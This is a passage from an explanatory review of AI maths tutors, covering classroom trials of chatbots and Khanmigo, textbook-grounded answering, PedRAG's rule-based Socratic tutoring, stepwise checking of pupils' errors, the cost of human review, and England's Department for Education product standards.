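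Bastani and colleagues think that copying from the plain chatbot did pupils more harm than learning its mistakes, even though it was wrong half the time. Most pupils just asked it for answers. Its reasoning errors lowered their practice scores but had no statistically significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Pupils should have been able to catch its arithmetic errors, but these lowered practice scores about as much as the reasoning errors did.

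The evidence for this is less decisive than it sounds. By the paper's estimates, pupils with the plain chatbot would have lost about 3.5 points on the exam even if it had always been right. The chatbot's average error rates account for about 2 more points, over a third of the total loss. These estimates are imprecise, and none differs from zero at the usual 5% level. Copying was probably the larger problem, but errors may have contributed quite a lot.

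A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would remove most of the errors, but pupils would still be tempted to copy. They might even copy more, since the answers would nearly always earn them marks.

The guarded version seems to have prevented the harm, but the experiment can't show which safeguard was responsible. The teachers' solutions made errors less likely, and the ban on giving answers made copying harder. Both safeguards depended on text that people had written for known exercises. Pupils with the guarded version still did no better on the exam than those with textbooks. No class had pre-written hints, so the trial can't show whether hints would have done better than either chatbot.

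### A tutor that pupils rarely asked

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Struggling pupils in those grades used Khan Academy's practice exercises and Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Struggling pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools already included other practice software. Khanmigo gave hints and guiding questions but was set up to withhold answers.

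Pupils assigned to the programme gained 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term than the others. Over a school year the effect was about 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In the second year, when pupils practised more, the effect was about 0.08.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises a larger figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole of the second year. This estimate adjusts for pupils who left the remedial sessions, often because their scores had improved. It assumes that the programme stopped helping them once they left, so if some of the benefit lasted, 0.14 is too high.

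None of these figures isolates Khanmigo's contribution, because the programme also changed which exercises pupils did and how much they practised. The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 standard deviations. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor range from about 0.005 on average to 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently, so the exercises alone could explain the whole result. Among pupils in the programme, those who mastered more skills made greater progress, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with greater progress once the researchers had accounted for the number of skills mastered.

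Khanmigo could hardly have had much effect, because pupils seldom used it. In the second year, 96% of the pupils whose records the researchers analysed sent it at least one message. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When pupils did write, they rarely discussed mathematics:

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages (%) |
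|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4 |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2 |
| A mathematical question or some reasoning | 14.5 |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" | 12.6 |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3 |

Some of the bare answers may mean the chat was working, since short questions from a tutor tend to get short replies. But even good replies can't help a pupil who never opens the chat. Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote.

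In the fence experiment, by contrast, the chat started after every answer, and after a mistake it continued until the learner found the equation or reached the limit. Those learners were also paid adults, who had more reason to cooperate than a 12-year-old in a remedial class. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach would get the pupils in Tennessee to talk to a tutor. For pupils who won't ask for help, a stored hint that appears after each mistake might help more than a more capable tutor that responds only when asked.

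### Hints for exercises and replies in conversation

None of these trials tested a tutor that retrieves whole replies from a bank, and the results for pre-written hints apply only loosely to such a tutor. Whoever wrote a hint on Eedi knew which question it would follow and which wrong answer the pupil would have chosen. A retrieval tutor has to find a suitable reply to whatever the pupil types, which the Italian tutor did badly. A school that is satisfied with its stored hints therefore can't assume a reply bank would work as well, even if the same teachers wrote both.

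The disadvantages of hints don't necessarily apply to a retrieval tutor either. Eedi's hints may have done worse than the tutoring chats mainly because a pupil can't answer a hint and get a response. A retrieval tutor can ask a question and respond to the answer, so it might keep some of the benefit of conversation if it chose its replies well enough. To find out how much, researchers would have to start chats with both kinds of tutor after the same mistakes on the same exercises, and give pupils equal time with each.

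## Tutors that combine stored text, generated text and human checks

A tutor can use both retrieved and generated replies. Rori generated its ordinary messages but switched to pre-written ones when a filter flagged something. In other designs, people supply a textbook, a set of hints, a teaching method or the final approval, and a language model does the rest. The remaining risks depend on which part the model does.

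### Answering from a textbook

Rori's developers also wanted it to answer open questions such as "what is monomial". Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 for this in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*. Their program found the subsection of a free prealgebra textbook most similar to the pupil's question and put it in the model's prompt.

They tested this on pupils' real questions. From 554 posts on the discussion board of Math Nation, an online mathematics platform, they kept 51 factual or conceptual questions that made sense on their own. GPT-3.5 answered each question under three sets of instructions. The first included no textbook content. The second, with light guidance, allowed it to use examples and language from the textbook section "only if it is relevant". The third, with strong guidance, required it to reference the section's content. Nine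 educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the answers, with three or four people judging the answers to each question.

The raters preferred the lightly guided answers to both the strongly guided ones and those written without the book. They noticed that the strongly guided answers stayed closest to the book, but ranked them no higher than the answers written without it.

One likely reason is that the program often found the wrong section. Three of the researchers judged only 17 of the 51 sections (33.3%) at least partly relevant, and 15 were on the wrong topic. The book covers prealgebra, while many of the pupils were studying algebra or geometry, so it sometimes had no suitable section. A model that has to reference an irrelevant section will bring in material the pupil didn't ask about. Even a relevant section is written for someone working through the chapter, so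 it is a clumsy answer for a pupil who wants to know what one word means.

The data support this explanation only in part. If light guidance helped by letting the model ignore useless sections, its advantage over strong guidance should have been largest where the section was least relevant. If anything, the advantage was larger where the section was more relevant, though the difference could easily be chance. The raters also didn't find the lightly guided answers noticeably closer to the book than the answers written without the book, so they may have preferred light guidance for reasons that have little to do with grounding. With 51 questions and raters who often disagreed about how grounded an answer was, the study could have missed a real relationship.

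A fourth instruction, which told the model to repeat the question and then copy out the most relevant paragraph, produced the most grounded answers. These answers were very close to retrieved replies. They scored highest on the automatic measures of word overlap, but Levonian and colleagues considered them poor tutoring because they weren't adapted to what the pupil had asked. The researchers left them out of the survey, so the educators never compared copied paragraphs with generated answers.

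Levonian and colleagues therefore separate groundedness from faithfulness. An answer is grounded if its content comes from the source, and faithful if it also answers the question. If a pupil asks how to multiply fractions and gets an accurate quotation about adding them, the answer is grounded but not faithful. A teacher who checked each sentence against the book would miss this error.

The educators surveyed also weren't asked whether the answers were true, so the survey is evidence of what educators prefer, not of how many errors a textbook prevents. The model can still misread a passage, as Shapiro and Lindemann pointed out, and it can rely only on its training for a question the book doesn't cover.

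### Choosing or adapting a checked hint

In a stricter design, the model would choose the reply but not write it. Suppose a teacher writes a dozen numbered hints for the equation 3x + 5 = 20. The program gives a language model the exercise, the solution, the conversation and the hints, and the model returns a number. The program sends that hint unchanged. If the model returns "none of these", or anything else that isn't a number on the list, the program sends a stored request to rephrase. Even if a pupil manipulates the model, the worst result is a badly chosen hint that the teacher wrote.

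This would also fix a major weakness of the Italian retriever, which chose its replies based only on the conversation. A model that has the solution can at least determine that x = 2 is wrong before it picks a hint.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a tutor with learners, so the evidence concerns only parts of the design. Eedi's multiple-choice format avoids the difficulty of choosing a hint. If pupils gave free answers, the model would first have to recognise the mistake, and the error-finding tests described earlier suggest that models are much worse at this than at solving the exercise. Pupils might also struggle to notice a wrongly chosen hint, because every hint on the list is about the right exercise.

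Letting the model adapt the hint could make it more useful. "Put your value back in and see whether both sides match" might become "Put 2 in place of x. Does 3 × 2 + 5 make 20?" But anything the model changes reaches the pupil unreviewed. If the teacher writes the second version as a template, ordinary code can fill in the pupil's value, and only that value is unreviewed. If the model can reword the hint freely, it is generating a reply with a good example to work from. McNichols and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did this fairly well when the example concerned the same mistake, and much worse when it had no matching example.

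A program could compare the reworded hint with the original and reject large changes. This would catch a hint that had turned into a paragraph about triangles, and could easily catch a changed number. But it might miss a dropped "not" in "You should not add 5 to both sides", which reverses the advice but leaves every other word the same.

### A fixed method with generated wording

In *PedRAG*, Nkambou, Nfor and Kengne fix the teaching method in advance and leave the wording to the model. They worry about what they call a behavioural hallucination, in which a tutor doesn't teach as its developer said it would. A fact-check would not find this failure. For example, a developer may describe a tutor as Socratic, meaning that it leads learners to an answer by asking questions. If a learner asks "What is 7 times 8?" and the tutor replies "56", the reply is true, but the tutor has not used the Socratic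 method.

To prevent it, they had GPT-4o read about 85 pages on Socratic teaching and extract 31 teaching actions, 12 quantities to track (such as the number of errors a learner has made), and 47 rules connecting them. During a lesson, a smaller model reads each message and updates the quantities. The program finds the rules that apply and chooses among them partly at random, so it doesn't get stuck repeating itself. GPT-4o then writes a reply that carries out the chosen action. In the example, the action is to find out what the learner already knows, so the tutor asks about patterns in multiplying by 7.

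Nkambou and colleagues ran 144 lessons with simulated students and had GPT-4o judge whether each of the 903 replies broke a Socratic principle:

| Tutor | Replies that broke the method (%) | Lessons ending in simulated mastery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.9 | 20.8 |
| Method described in the prompt | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| PedRAG | 11.1 | 87.5 |

The middle row is a useful warning for schools because most developers control a tutor's teaching style by describing it in the prompt. In the example, that tutor sounded Socratic but gave the answer before inviting the learner to understand why, which left the learner nothing to work out.

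PedRAG's lead is probably exaggerated. GPT-4o judged its own replies, using principles from the same texts that supplied PedRAG's rules. The mastery figures are almost useless as a measure of learning, since a language model played the students and presumably already knew its times tables. One character, Struggling Sarah, reached mastery in every PedRAG lesson, while Curious Carlos did so in 87.5%, which isn't what a teacher would expect from real children.

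Following a method strictly can also be bad teaching. In another example, a learner says "Am I doing this right? I'm not sure." The judge counted the reply "Yes, that's correct!" as a critical violation, though a nervous pupil might need to hear that. Nkambou and colleagues acknowledge the problem, attributing about 40% of PedRAG's remaining violations to cases in which it asked another question when a frustrated learner needed direct help.

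A teacher could read the 31 actions and 47 rules in an hour or two, and should, because a language model extracted them. The teacher would then know what kinds of move the tutor can make, but not which one it will choose or how it will word its reply. Any reply could still contain a factual error, and the study didn't count such errors.

### Checking the learner's work first

Many AI tutors judge a learner's solution and write the reply in a single step. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) describe a program that first examines the solution and records what it finds. A model then uses those findings to write the reply.

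They collected 1,002 correct and incorrect solutions to word problems and had teachers mark the first wrong step. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 0.59 at deciding whether a solution was correct, and 0.97 when it had a reference solution to compare with. It did much worse at finding the first wrong step, scoring 0.42 alone and 0.61 with the reference. Even the 0.97 may overstate its ability, because a language model had produced the incorrect solutions and the correct ones were reworded versions of the official answers. The test therefore had few of the unusual but valid methods that pupils come up with.

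Daheim and colleagues tried several ways of reporting a learner's mistake. One was a short label for the type of mistake, such as "careless" or "guess". Another was a free-text description of the particular error, written by a language model. The third, step alignment, compares the learner's steps with those of a reference solution and lists which ones match, which are missing and which are extra.

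For the alignment, the program turns every step into a vector and measures how similar each of the learner's steps is to each reference step. It then looks for the matching with the highest total score that keeps the steps in order. With the settings that worked best, a pair with a similarity s of at least 0.9 counts as a match and adds s to the total. A less similar pair adds s − 1, which is negative. The program can also leave a step unmatched, at a cost of 0.1. Leaving both steps of a pair unmatched costs 0.2, so the program accepts an imperfect pair over that alternative only if

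s − 1 > −0.2,

which means a similarity above 0.8. Below that, it records one step as missing and the other as extra.

This procedure gives a developer a record of every comparison, which a language model's description does not. But its alignments were right only 61.4% of the time on 30 hand-aligned examples, compared with 43.6% when the similarities were random. It also relies on encoders, which Deng and colleagues found bad at telling numbers apart. The procedure might well match "20 − 5 = 15" with "20 − 5 = 16", and the tutor would then overlook the mistake.

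Four teachers judged replies in 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them:

| Reply | Points out the cause of the mistake (%) | Correct (%) | Offers a next step without the full answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 30.0 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with a label | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| GPT-3.5 with a description of the error | 57.5 | 62.5 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with aligned steps | 57.5 | 60.0 | 27.5 |
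| Human teacher | 35.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |

The description raised the number of correct replies from 15 to 25 out of 40. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true benefit could be much smaller. The short label did not seem to improve correctness, which is discouraging for any tutor that sorts mistakes into a few broad types and keeps one stored hint for each.

The human teachers' score of 45% is a reason not to take these percentages literally. The judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, and a language model that answered the same questions rated 82% of the human replies correct. Perhaps some judges marked replies incorrect for being merely general questions. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single figure.

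A wrong description of a learner's mistake can make the tutor's reply worse as well as mislead the learner. When Llama 3, an open model, wrote replies from its own descriptions, the judges accepted 71.4% of the replies based on a correct description and 33.3% of those based on an incorrect one. With GPT-3.5, the figure was 62.5% either way. These groups are tiny (judging by the percentages, Llama 3 had 12 incorrect descriptions). Harder problems may also have caused both the wrong descriptions and the bad replies, because Llama 3 did much worse at both on problems with five steps than on those with three. Even if the whole difference came from the descriptions, a perfect check of them would leave more than a quarter of Llama 3's replies unacceptable, because the model can still explain a mistake badly when its description is correct.

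Later results from Srivatsa and colleagues and from Yasir and colleagues suggest that the quality of the check is still the main obstacle, although exam marking with gemini-3.8-flash has gone much better. For algebra, ordinary code can check the answer, and this check would help a reply bank as much as a generator.

### A person who approves each reply

Language models' mistakes matter less if a person reads every reply before the pupil does, as human tutors did in the LearnLM trial. The pupil gets a reply that fits the conversation, with some of the assurance of a stored reply. However, the school has to pay someone to read the replies in every lesson, whereas a teacher only has to read a bank of stored replies once.

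The cost is easy to estimate with some invented but plausible times. Suppose a tutor needs 10 seconds to approve a good draft and 40 to repair a bad one, and a quarter of the drafts need repair, roughly as in that trial. The average is

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 17.5 seconds.

With drafts to work from, the class imagined earlier, with 600 messages in a 45-minute lesson, would create 175 minutes of work and need four tutors. If the tutors wrote every reply themselves at 40 seconds each, the school would need nine. On these assumptions, drafts cut the staff needed by more than half, but most schools still could not come close to affording four extra adults in every mathematics lesson.

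Much of this effort would go into reading drafts that have nothing wrong with them. The tutors who checked LearnLM's drafts found a factual error in only about one in 720. At 17.5 seconds per draft, catching one error takes three and a half hours of continuous reading. The tutors also used that time to improve many drafts in other ways. But if approval is meant only to catch false statements, each one caught takes more reading time as models get better.

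Human review may also get less reliable, because someone who has approved several hundred good drafts in a row will find it hard to read the next one with the same suspicion. The reviewer's experience matters too. In *AI Knows Best?*, novices followed an AI's wrong advice more often than experienced tutors did, so a school that hires inexperienced reviewers to save money could lose some of the protection it is paying for.

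Having people check only the doubtful drafts would take less staff time. If a checking program flagged one in ten of a lesson's 600 drafts, one tutor could review those 60 in 40 minutes, at 40 seconds each. But suppose 12 of the 600 drafts were misleading and the program flagged only 8 of them. The other 4 would go straight to pupils, and they would tend to be plausible, since the program had missed them. The school would be relying on the same kind of check that Daheim and colleagues found so difficult to get right.

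Schools could get more use from each approved reply by storing it and offering it again to pupils who make the same mistake on the same exercise. Over time, the stored replies would form a bank in which each reply is linked to a particular exercise and mistake. This would work best for popular exercises with a few common mistakes, and would do little for a pupil who asked a question of their own.

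When the British government planned an AI tutoring programme, professional tutors asked it to consult them first, partly because they feared the tools would lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*).

### What the authorities in England ask of products for pupils

The main official document in England is the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards that the department updated in January 2026. The standards are mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges, and they cover far more than offensive language.

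The department expects products to filter harmful content throughout a conversation, including images, misspelled words and text in other languages. A product should alert staff when a pupil seeks such content or discloses something that suggests a risk of harm. Before activating the product, a school should have to enter contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils from harm.

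Several of the newer standards concern teaching. By default, a tutor should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also be hard for a pupil to switch from a coaching mode to one that gives answers, a standard ChatGPT's study mode would presumably fail. PedRAG's results suggest that an instruction in the prompt won't reliably stop a model from giving answers away.

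Other standards forbid flattery, unjustified confidence and wording that makes the software seem like a person, such as "I think". Products should also detect distress, including mentions of self-harm and indirect signs such as a jump in night-time use, and always direct the pupil to human help.

The standards are for generative products, so a tutor that only retrieves replies may fall outside them. They are still a useful list of things a school might want from any tutor, and stored replies would make some of them much easier to achieve than others:

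| What the department expects | Do stored replies help? |
|---|---|
| No harmful content, even if a pupil tries to provoke it | Yes, provided that someone has read the bank |
| No wording that suggests a person | Yes. A search finds every "I think" in the bank |
| Responses to distress that point to human help | Yes, once the program has recognised the distress |
| Safety testing before each new version | Partly. The replies may be the same, but the choices may not |
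| Hints first, and solutions only after a genuine attempt | Partly. The bank can leave out solutions, but the program must recognise an attempt |
| No flattery or unjustified confidence | Partly. "Great job!" is flattery only after a poor answer |
| Detection of distress and alerts to staff | No |
| Records of use and time limits | No |

A bank of replies taken straight from recorded lessons would break the rule about "I think", since the tutors were people and could reasonably use such phrases. Editing all the replies would take a while but would only need to be done once. A generative tutor needs an instruction to avoid such wording and a check that its replies follow it.

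Distress is the more serious problem, because a good stored message is useless if the program can't detect when to send it. If a pupil writes "no one will help", one of the phrases the department lists, a retriever that looks for the most similar lesson might pick one in which the tutor told a frustrated pupil, "Don't give up, you're nearly there!" Both kinds of tutor therefore need a separate system to monitor what pupils write, and the department wants that system to consider how pupils use the product too.

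The standards have no section on factual accuracy. The department expects a product to perform consistently as intended and not to mislead its users, but sets no limit on how many of a tutor's statements may be false. A tutor could have excellent filters, alerts and time limits and still teach pupils the wrong formula for the area of a circle. Schools that want to know how often a tutor makes such errors would have to ask for other evidence.

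It is also unclear how a school would know whether a product meets the standards. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the EDDS Institute, which had audited ten educational platforms, argued that compliance on paper doesn't show whether a product works safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of what systems do in use. A checklist, for example, would have recorded that ChatGPT had parental alerts but not how often they failed.

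The government plans to go beyond guidance with a certification scheme for educational technology, which ministers announced on 10 November 2026 and the department will run itself. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) says that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that the proposals include AI tutoring tools.

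A week later, the education minister Paul Waugh went further, telling a Conservative who had asked about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" that chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a scheme that would certify AI tutors, unless Waugh meant general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. That reading would fit with the minister's remarks on 3 November that schools wanted to be certain the products they bought were safe and that a code of practice was on its way (Tes, *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister*, 2026). It would also fit with an April ministerial answer, which said that any use of AI by pupils needed careful assessment of its benefits and risks but did not rule it out (Bailey, *Primary Education*, 2026).

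If the government restricts chatbots, it will have to decide whether a tutor with a reply bank counts as one. To a pupil, it looks much the same as a tutor that generates its replies. Inspectors could read a bank before certifying it, but they would still have to test both kinds of tutor in conversation to see how each replies to a pupil who is wrong, upset or asking for the answer.
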